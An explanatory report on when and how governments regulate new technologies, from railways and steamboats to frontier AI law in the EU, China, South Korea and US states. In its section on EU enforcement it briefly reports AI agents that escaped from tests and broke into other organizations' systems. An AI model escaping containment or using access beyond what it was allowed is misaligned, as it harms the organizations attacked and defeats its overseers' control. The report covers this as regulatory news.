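Now suppose that any company can escape punishment by spending $10,000 on lawyers, politicians or threats. It will do this whenever the penalty would exceed $10,000. The table shows the smallest total penalty that would persuade companies of different sizes to buy the brakes.

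| Trains | Strict liability | Negligence | Inspection | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $800 | All three |
| 8 | $16,000 | $8,000 | $1,600 | Negligence and inspection |
| 30 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $6,000 | Inspection only |
| 60 | $120,000 | $60,000 | $12,000 | None |

Courts punish only the few companies that have accidents, so each penalty has to be large to deter others, which gives companies more reason to fight it. Inspectors catch many more offenders and can deter them with smaller penalties. This advantage disappears if inspectors rarely find violations.

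Unlike strict liability, inspection can make companies buy safety equipment they don't need. Some railroads might run on such flat, quiet lines that better brakes would make no difference, but the inspector in the model cannot tell which ones, so every company has to buy the brakes. In the example, the brakes cost $100 per train and prevent $200 of harm, but only at companies that need them. The rule therefore does more good than harm only if more than half of the companies need the brakes, assuming the companies are of similar size.

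The most important assumption is that subverting justice costs a large company the same as a small one. If a company with 60 trains had to pay 15 times as much as a company with four, growth would not affect which laws worked. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that during the industrial revolution, the harm a company caused grew roughly in proportion to its size, but the cost of subverting justice did not. They accept that the cost can rise when two large companies fight each other, because a corrupt judge can sell the decision to the higher bidder.

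When a company is too big for any of the three to work, as in the last row, they recommend doing nothing unless the government can first change the conditions. It could make subversion harder by hiring officials on merit instead of through political machines, or it could break up the largest companies. American reformers tried both in the early twentieth century.

### Does the growth of companies explain the timing?

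If Glaeser and Shleifer are right, regulation should follow the growth of large companies. The United States from 1887 to 1917 fits this prediction best. In 1888 Charles Eliot, the president of Harvard, observed that one modestly sized Boston railroad had three times as many employees as the government of Massachusetts. Over the next three decades, Congress and the states created regulators for railroad rates, food, medicines and banks.

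But Glaeser and Shleifer concede that companies had been large enough to justify regulation for years, and possibly decades, before most of these laws passed. They suggest too few voters had suffered at first. By the 1890s many more people worked in factories, lived in corrupt cities or shipped goods on railroads with no competitors. Cheap national magazines that exposed business scandals also helped, as did President Theodore Roosevelt. This explanation is plausible, but it attributes the timing of the laws to voters and politicians. The model explains only why inspection was a good idea.

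Steamboats and cars are the worst fit for Glaeser and Shleifer's explanation that regulation came when corporations grew too large for the courts to handle. They think American courts could usually cope with the harm companies did in 1830, yet Congress ordered steamboat boiler inspections in 1838, long before the rise of giant corporations. Congress did not set general standards for car design until 1966, although General Motors was already one of the largest companies in the world by the 1930s.

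Caputo offers a simpler reason for creating commissions to control railroad rates: judges and legislatures were too slow and lacked the expertise. This also fits steamboats, since even an honest judge could not test every boiler. Both explanations could be true, but if expertise is what matters, a complicated technology may need inspectors even when the companies that use it are too small and weak to corrupt a court.

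*Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* argues that regulators, like judges, are open to bias and subversion, so neither is always better. Regulators also depend on courts to enforce their decisions. In 1897, for example, the Supreme Court denied the Interstate Commerce Commission the power to set rates. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that a court is harder to subvert when a powerful agency brings the case instead of an injured individual. That is reasonable, but the Commission lost because of the wording of its statute, which an honest court could also have held against it.

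### Rules that companies want

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. His main reason, as summarized in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), is that a few companies have a lot to gain from a rule, while the cost is spread thinly over the public. For example, a rule that bars new competitors might raise prices enough to cost 10 million customers an extra $1 each per year. If five companies share that money, each gains $2 million a year and can easily pay a lobbyist, while no customer will spend a day fighting the rule to save $1.

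Stigler tested this idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from railroads. Limits tended to be looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where railroads carried freight over longer distances, on which trucks competed with them less. This suggests that the limits reflected the strength of the interests on each side as well as the condition of the roads.

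Under Stigler's theory, economic regulation should arrive when companies want protection from new rivals or conflicting local laws. The state electricity commissions fit this theory well, because they protected existing companies from competitors, as Samuel Insull had wanted. But even Insull had to wait 15 years for Illinois to create one.

The Public Utility Act of 1935 fits Stigler's explanation worst, because the electricity industry campaigned heavily against it and it led to the breakup of many of the largest holding companies. Glaeser and Shleifer also reject his explanation for 1887 to 1917, saying that the industries and the corrupt politicians strongly opposed the new regulation. Their claim is a little too sweeping, since some railroads supported the 1903 ban on secret rebates, but it holds for the Hepburn Act of 1906.

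Stigler's theory explains what laws contain better than why they pass, because companies that could not prevent regulation could still influence its terms. Carmakers could not stop the 1966 safety law after the Nader scandal, but they kept its fines low and gained protection from differing state standards. In 1962 drug companies had to accept tests of whether their drugs worked, but they kept their patent rights.

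Carvão and colleagues note that regulatory capture need not involve corruption. Officials may rely on companies for technical information, or hope to work for them later. Capture can also happen long after a law passes, so a captured agency does not show that the industry asked to be regulated. Toward the end of the twentieth century, some companies did start to prefer regulation to lawsuits, according to Glaeser and Shleifer, because juries were awarding such large damages that obeying a regulator cost less.

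### The race between learning and lobbying

*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2024) describes the regulation of any new industry as a race. Officials usually cannot identify the right rules in advance, because many of a technology's effects on society appear only when people use it. They learn more as the industry grows, but growth also gives the industry political power, so by the time officials know what to do, companies may be able to stop them.

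Callander lists four things that make politicians listen to an industry: the number of voters who depend on it for work, the public's sympathy for it, its money, and whether its supporters live where their votes matter. An industry with factories in many electoral districts may therefore have more influence than a richer one with a few offices in a single city. Money alone can still cause problems, and he points out that cryptocurrency companies became the largest political donors in the 2024 American elections.

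The first companies to gain power may also use it against their competitors. They can lobby for technical standards that suit their own products, and those standards make it risky for a new company to try a different design. Investors then fund imitations of the first design, even if another would have been better. Harold Brown's campaign for a low limit on alternating-current voltage would have helped Edison in this way, but it failed.

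One of the two ways Callander suggests to keep officials in control is to give an independent agency clear authority over the technology before the industry becomes powerful. Congress would then find it hard to overrule the agency, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Caputo reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of such agencies from dismissal by the president. That weakened this safeguard, because a company without enough support in the Senate may now only need to persuade the president.

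The other is to keep the sources of political power from building up in the same companies. For instance, the law could separate the part of an industry with the most money from the part with the most employees. Callander hopes that companies with different interests would then compete in politics as well as in the market, and that their lobbying would reveal what they privately know about the technology.

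British railways in the 1840s fit his theory best. Parliament regulated their safety in 1840, but by 1844 the companies were strong enough to help weaken Gladstone's plan for public control of profits and ownership. American car safety is the worst fit, because no senator voted against the 1966 bill even though the industry was very rich by then.

### Did political control become harder with time?

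Callander and Perez disagree about when strong laws are most likely. If Callander is right, government control over an industry should weaken as the industry grows, so effective laws should usually come early or not at all. Perez expects governments to hold back at first and then carry out major reforms after a financial crash. In the cases below, lawmakers passed a stronger law after an earlier one proved too weak or too narrow.

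| Technology | Earlier law | Stronger law | Years between | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, United States | 1838 | 1852 | 14 | Explosions and a fire |
| Railway safety, Britain | 1842 | 1889 | 47 | Armagh collision |
| Railroad rates, United States | 1887 | 1906 | 19 | Campaign by shippers and the president |
| Radio, United States | 1912 | 1927 | 15 | Court rulings and interference |
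| Medicines, United States | 1906 | 1938 | 32 | Sulfanilamide deaths |
| Medicines, United States | 1938 | 1962 | 24 | Thalidomide |
| Electricity prices and ownership, United States | 1907 (states) | 1935 (federal) | 28 | Collapse of holding companies |

The stronger laws came 14 to 47 years after the earlier ones, when most of these industries were much larger, which is hard to reconcile with Callander's account. Perez's account fits little better, because only the electricity law was mainly a response to a financial collapse. The 1938 drug law partly fits it, since reformers introduced an earlier version of the bill in 1933, after the crash of 1929 had brought a reforming government to power.

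Growing industries also create opponents, whom Callander's race largely leaves out. As American railroads expanded, more farmers paid their rates and more workers risked being crushed by their couplers, and both groups organized. Glaeser and Shleifer quote the legal historian Lawrence Friedman, who wrote that the victims' rage counted for very little in 1840 but that "by 1890, it was a roaring force". Voters, unions and business customers can therefore gain power at the same time as the industry.

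An industry can also lose its influence quickly. Public sympathy is one of the four sources of power on Callander's list, and General Motors lost much of it within weeks because of the scandal over Nader. The company was as rich as before and employed as many people, but few senators wanted to be seen defending it. Callander's framework can therefore explain why the government sometimes regains control, although he expects that control to decline as the industry grows.

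The table is still consistent with the idea that lobbying delays laws, because it includes only industries that eventually came under stronger rules and omits any company that blocked them permanently. Successful resistance may also partly explain the long gaps. British railways and the owners of private wagons kept coupling rules out of the 1889 Act, even though the Armagh disaster had made safety a national issue. Parliament also loosened the electricity law in 1888 by giving companies better terms, although by then many people thought the original law had been too harsh.

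Callander's suggestion that a divided industry is easier to regulate has better support. British railways were divided over automatic brakes in 1889, and established radio stations wanted protection from newcomers in 1927. Both industries had grown for years without uniting, so their size was a poor predictor of how well they could resist a law.

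## Is it better to regulate early or to wait?

Legislatures have usually regulated a technology when they had the votes, which may not have been the best time to do it. A congressional committee proposed federal steamboat inspectors in 1832, but Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852. The delay shows how hard it was to pass such a law, but it does not show that inspection would have been premature in 1832. Whether it is wise to act early depends mainly on how much officials can learn by waiting and how hard it will be to change course afterward.

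### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty of timing regulation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, other industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his best-known line, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

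Collingridge's own example was the car, according to *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996). In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution from millions of cars. Decades later everyone could see the pollution, but the car was hard to change because too much else depended on it.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. He advised governments and engineers to prefer decisions whose mistakes would show up quickly and cost little to fix. Genus and Stirling (2018) say in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his arguments in depth.

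Croy objects that flexibility costs money. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could judge how much to spend on monitoring the air either. He also thinks that people are rarely completely ignorant of a technology's effects. In 1990, for instance, people could predict the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could predict those of petrol cars.

The history of safety law suggests that the dilemma is real but often milder than Collingridge's wording implies. Boiler explosions were an obvious problem long before Congress acted on them. Late control was also possible, since the first federal car standards applied about 16 months after the Act of 1966, even though the industry was mature and powerful. But Congress could require seat belts much more easily than it could have undone the suburbs built around the car.

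A related difficulty is that technology advances faster than law can adapt, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. A faster legislature would reduce this problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because lawmakers still would not know what to forbid. Brookings notes that the spindle, a hallmark of the first Industrial Revolution, took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, which gave governments time to respond. Governments have much less time to respond to a technology that spreads in a few years.

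### A model of gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) worked out how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. In their model, every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some industries could return to the old technology, but others would be stuck with the new one.

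Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year makes it less likely. In their main example, the initial probability is 20 percent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. A safe technology would certainly get through its first 20 years without a disaster, while a dangerous one would have only a 37 percent chance of doing so. After 20 quiet years, the probability that the technology is dangerous is therefore

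(0.2 × 0.37) ÷ (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8) ≈ 8 percent.

An industry should switch once its immediate gain in output exceeds its expected loss from getting stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman calculate this loss by multiplying the chance of a disaster in the near future by the chance of getting stuck and by the total loss that would follow. If no disaster happens, the gain grows over time and the danger falls, so every industry eventually switches, starting with the least harmful.

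The example assumes that half of the industries using the new technology would get stuck and that yearly damage would be one to five times their output. It also assumes that the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and that people discount the future at 4 percent a year, valuing $104 next year the same as $100 now. The table applies the model's formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

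| Years without a disaster | Probability that the technology is dangerous | Industries that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Industries that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Faster growth speeds up adoption slightly at first but then slows it considerably, because the damage grows with the technology's productivity. If a stuck industry loses $1 in the first year, and the loss then grows as fast as the technology, the present value of all its losses depends heavily on that growth rate. With a 4 percent discount rate, it is $1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about $71, if the technology grows at 2.6 percent. At 3.8 percent growth, it is $1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.038), or $500. The benefits of a fast-growing technology also lie mostly in the distant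 future, so waiting a few years loses relatively little of them.

### What the result depends on

The size of this effect depends heavily on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate. With growth at 3.8 percent and a discount rate of 4 percent, losses many decades away count almost as much as losses now. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the initial probability of 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, so 60 years is an illustration rather than a forecast. They ask readers to interpret their conclusions cautiously.

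The result that faster growth calls for slower adoption depends on the damage being large. If an industry's damage would be smaller than its output from the new technology, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Irreversibility matters even more. If every industry could return to the old technology after a disaster, each should switch as soon as the new one was more productive. The result also depends on regulators being unable to prevent harmful uses while allowing good ones. If they could, faster adoption might be best.

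In the model, private firms switch to the new technology too early because they ignore some of the harm they do to others. They may also switch in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy, so one of the most harmful uses could be among the first. A uniform tax on the technology would delay adoption in every industry but would not change the order.

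Acemoglu and Lensman prove that when firms ignore some of the harm a technology could do, some temporary ban on its use in the most harmful industries is always better than no regulation. They assume that industries differ only in the damage they could do. The regulator also has to know which industries are the most dangerous, because banning the technology in the wrong ones could make matters worse.

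### Learning from use

In the model, society learns about the danger at the same rate however many industries use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and argues that many harms appear only once people use a technology. If so, officials could not learn about those harms by delaying adoption.

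His own model has two periods, and the chance of detecting a harmful technology in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it. Suppose using the technology across the whole economy brings $1 of benefit per period, but there is a 35 percent chance that it also does $3 of damage. On average, a period of full use loses 5 cents ($1 − 0.35 × $3), so a government that could not learn whether the technology was harmful would reject it.

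If adoption is reversible, the government should still allow full use. It expects to lose 5 cents in the first period, but by the second it will know whether the technology is harmful. There is a 65 percent chance that the technology is safe and will bring another $1, worth 90 cents today if the government discounts the second period by 10 percent. The expected total is −$0.05 + 0.65 × $0.90, or about 54 cents.

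If adoption is irreversible, full use would lose about 10 cents over the two periods, because the government would learn of the harm but could not stop it. Adoption in half of the economy would gain about 9 cents, because it has a reasonable chance of revealing the harm while limiting how much of the economy is stuck with the technology. Gans therefore finds that when adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimistic government more cautious but can persuade a mildly pessimistic one to try the technology.

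Drug law has examples of both learning from tests and learning from use. The Massengill company could have discovered that its sulfanilamide elixir was poisonous by testing it on animals. But Callander and Li (2024) point out in *Regulating an Innovative Industry* that the painkiller OxyContin passed its clinical trials and still caused an epidemic of addiction. Car safety also depended on learning from use, since the Cornell researchers needed reports of real crashes to find out how often doors burst open. That learning took decades, and many people died in the meantime, which is a drawback of Gans's approach if nobody collects the evidence promptly.

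Limited trials are a compromise between regulating early and waiting. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments over a pause in AI development. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that regulators first decide whether a system needs a limited test, then use the results to approve or withdraw it. It argues that taxes alone would not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot observe what each one expects. But a small trial may miss harms that appear only when millions of people change their behavior, such as the effects of a social media algorithm.

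### What firms know and officials do not

Companies may already know about a danger that officials are waiting to discover. Steven Callander, who described the race between learning and lobbying, worked with Hongyi Li to examine whether a regulator can get this information by asking the companies. In their model, an established firm dominates the old market, and several firms have developed versions of a new technology. The firms know how good or harmful each version would be, but the regulator does not. Only the firm with the best version will make any money from the new market.

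The newcomers currently earn nothing, so a newcomer that expects to win will recommend approval even if the technology is harmful, and the regulator learns little from its recommendation. The established firm's support is more informative because it has existing profits to lose, but it will support the new technology only if it expects to win the new market as well. If all firms are equally likely to have the best version, this happens at most half the time with two firms and at most one time in ten with ten firms. A cautious regulator who waits for the established firm's recommendation will therefore approve fewer innovations as competition increases.

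Callander and Li give the example of FM radio. In the 1930s the established broadcaster RCA told the Federal Communications Commission that FM would interfere with AM stations and with television. The Commission restricted FM, which delayed its spread by more than a decade. RCA eventually profited from FM anyway. A government that regulates early may have to rely on companies like RCA for evidence of harm.

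Callander and Li suggest letting the established firm use the innovation before its rivals may enter, which would give it less reason to hide the benefits. But their model covers only claims that a regulator cannot check. Parliament reduced this problem for railways by letting inspectors visit the lines from 1840 and question staff from 1871. Such powers are useful even before a government decides what to require, because waiting alone does not make companies reveal what they know.

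### The case for waiting

In an article for CEPA, an American think tank, the telecoms consultant Brian Williamson argues that regulators of steam and electricity rightly waited until particular dangers became visible, which allowed the technologies to raise productivity, income and life expectancy. He thinks governments should regulate harmful uses, whether a person or a machine is responsible. For example, a country worried about mass surveillance may need a surveillance law but not an AI law.

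Williamson also points out that human decisions are far from perfect, so delaying a better system does harm too. An opinion piece from the Manhattan Institute describes companies that stopped using hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, even though the algorithms had chosen more on merit than people did alone. The account covers companies the author works with, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

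Williamson is right that many successful rules addressed specific dangers. The 1852 steamboat law limited boiler pressure, and Parliament used early accident reports to write its 1842 rules on level crossings. But he is wrong to suggest that regulators generally waited. Parliament passed a national electricity law within about a year of Britain's first public power station, and it created railway inspectors ten years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened.

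Officials also learned very little from some of the delays. British railway inspectors knew by 1877 which brakes they wanted, but Parliament did not let the Board of Trade require them until after the Armagh collision in 1889. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for patience does not apply to this delay, because the danger and the remedy were both known. Steamboats are better evidence that waiting led to deaths, since explosions fell sharply after the law of 1852. However, boilers had already been getting safer for decades without effective regulation.

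The Locomotive Acts and the Electric Lighting Act, the usual examples of premature law, probably delayed their industries by a few years. This is evidence against their specific requirements, such as a walking attendant for every car and harsh compulsory purchase terms for every power company, but not against all early rules. Parliament's railway inspection law of 1840 was also early, and investors still put large sums into railways over the next few years.

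*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives a more recent example, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wrote it to deal with home taping, but personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. The paper also discusses the argument that excessive regulation of nuclear power caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by prolonging air pollution from other fuels. That figure depends on how many nuclear plants companies would have built under looser rules, which nobody can observe. The argument also concerns how strict the rules were more than when they began.

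### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid strict AI rules for now but prepare to regulate competently if they have to. Officials would hire experts, set up secure testing, arrange to get information from companies and obtain flexible legal powers. The proposal resembles Collingridge's advice to keep options open, but applies it to the government as well as to the technology.

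One argument against waiting rests on four assumptions. Within ten years, AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody can yet predict its abilities or risks. Its military uses would make some government oversight inevitable. Competent institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for proof of danger will be unprepared when the danger comes.

They reject a completely free market because nobody would accept one in nuclear weapons, and transformative AI might have comparable military uses. They also reject a ban on everything that developers cannot prove safe, since regulation can do more harm than the risk it addresses. Preparation would mainly cost public money, and they would spend almost any amount. They think even a measure with only a 5 percent chance of helping would be worthwhile.

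This last argument works only if the measure cannot do much harm. Winter and Bullock themselves warn that regulatory systems are hard to change once they exist. A government might use an emergency power too early, or a company might capture the agency that holds it. Croy's objection to Collingridge applies here too, because officials who know little about the future must still choose which options to fund.

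Some historical evidence supports preparation. The Federal Trade Commission spent seven years investigating electricity holding companies, which gave Congress detailed evidence when it legislated in 1935. The steamboat law of 1871 let a board update technical rules without a new act each time. But expertise without legal power can achieve little, as British inspectors found when companies ignored their advice on brakes.

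The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research are probably the best example of early rules that were easy to correct. The NIH had made them a condition of its grants, so it could relax them without asking Congress, but this also meant that they did not bind privately funded companies.

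## What binding rules does frontier AI already face, and how soon did they come?

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, already face binding rules in the European Union, China, South Korea and California. The US Congress has passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI. China's main rules took effect less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The EU could not fine a developer under its AI law until 44 months after the release. Most of these laws require companies to publish or report information. A few let officials restrict a model's release, and none requires a licence to train one.

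### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The draft regulated AI mainly according to how it was used, such as for sorting job applicants, and had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added those duties during negotiations.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but applies in stages. Bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2, 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

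The duties depend partly on how much computation was used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", roughly a danger large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Commission is reviewing the 10²⁵ threshold.

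Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, explain their models' abilities and limits to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

Developers of systemic-risk models have further duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the requirement to evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave badly. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft or tampering. The duty to reduce risk goes beyond disclosure, but the Act does not specify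 how much risk is too much.

Much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice written by independent experts. A developer that does not follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, for withholding information, or for refusing access to a model that officials want to evaluate. It must first hear the company's defense, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

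The strongest power is in *Article 93*, which lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. It may negotiate first, and can make a developer's promises to reduce systemic risk legally binding. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

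### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, less than a month after receiving them. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. In the first, the Commission asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitored models already on the market. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance.

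That second group suggests that many companies did little during the year when the Commission could not punish them. The evidence is inconclusive because some of their models may have been old enough to qualify for the extension to 2027.

On November 6, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, another American developer, about AI agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organizations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. The companies had filed incident reports, but she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

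Virkkunen told the same reporters that the Act requires developers of very capable models to use outside experts for testing. Article 55 requires testing but does not explicitly require outsiders to do it. The call for independent evaluators comes mainly from the voluntary code, so a company that has not signed the code might dispute her reading.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the escapes. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises this question, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Article 2 helps the companies by excluding research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. The Commission could argue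 that a test was no longer confined to the laboratory once an agent attacked another organization's servers.

Euronews said the Commission was investigating the two companies in October. But on November 9, ECO quoted Virkkunen as saying that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible. By early December, the Commission had not announced any fines under the general-purpose rules.

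The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The two figures may not count exactly the same jobs.

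### The rules the EU postponed and the ban it added

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as AI used to select employees, judge creditworthiness or control medical devices. A frontier developer must meet them if it sells such a system itself. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products that already had their own safety laws.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards were not ready. Parliament approved the change on June 16, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amending law took effect on July 27, six days before the first deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The law moved the two deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months.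 Lawfare notes that the postponement did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

The same amendment banned the sale or use in the EU of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, just over four months after the amendment, while the Commission was still seeking comments on its guidelines. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and individuals can also go to court.

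### China and South Korea

On November 25, 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, three Chinese agencies adopted rules on "deep synthesis", which included software that generated text, images and speech. The rules took effect on January 10, 2023, and required companies to label content that might mislead people.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services then took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but exempt research and development of systems not offered to the public. Companies must use lawful training data, protect personal information and prevent content that the state forbids, including anything that might undermine its authority. An April 2023 draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version only requires companies to take effective measures to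 make it more accurate.

A company whose service could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, large chatbots need clearance before they open to the general public. Baidu, a Chinese search company, opened its chatbot Ernie on August 31, 2023, after receiving clearance. Officials can order a company to correct or suspend a service, and other laws on data and cybersecurity provide for fines. China has come closer than any of the other countries to licensing the release of a model, although its assessment focuses more on forbidden content than on loss of control or help with weapons.

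South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and must take extra precautions with AI used in areas such as health care and hiring. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must also assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The science ministry can order corrections and impose fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but it said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

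### California and New York

California's legislature tried to limit the release of dangerous models before it settled for requiring disclosure. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that a threshold based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models caused harm.

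Newsom signed a much milder law, SB 53, exactly one year later, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It uses the same computing threshold but puts most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and report publicly on each new frontier model. Developers must notify the state's emergency office of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

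Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework. This makes the law slightly stronger than a pure disclosure law. But developers write their own frameworks, and the law sets no standard for when a model is too dangerous to release.

New York followed a similar course. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to SB 53, without that ban, and signed the bill in December 2025. The Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so its main duties were not yet in force in December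 2026.

Other states have also taken up AI bills. Illinois lawmakers addressed frontier models in SB 315. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, had asked for a veto. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans and incident reports from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it then died in the Senate.

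### The attempts to override state law

Preempting state law normally requires a federal statute or a valid rule made under one. Congress has considered proposals to preempt state AI laws but has not enacted any. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the vote as one of a series of setbacks for the industry's campaign for a single national standard.

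President Donald Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws through the executive branch. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House published a framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

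Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the authority to cancel state laws. EPIC seems right about the executive order, which directs federal officials but does not repeal any state's law. The Commission's argument is more complicated because it relies on existing federal statutes. No court has yet accepted it.

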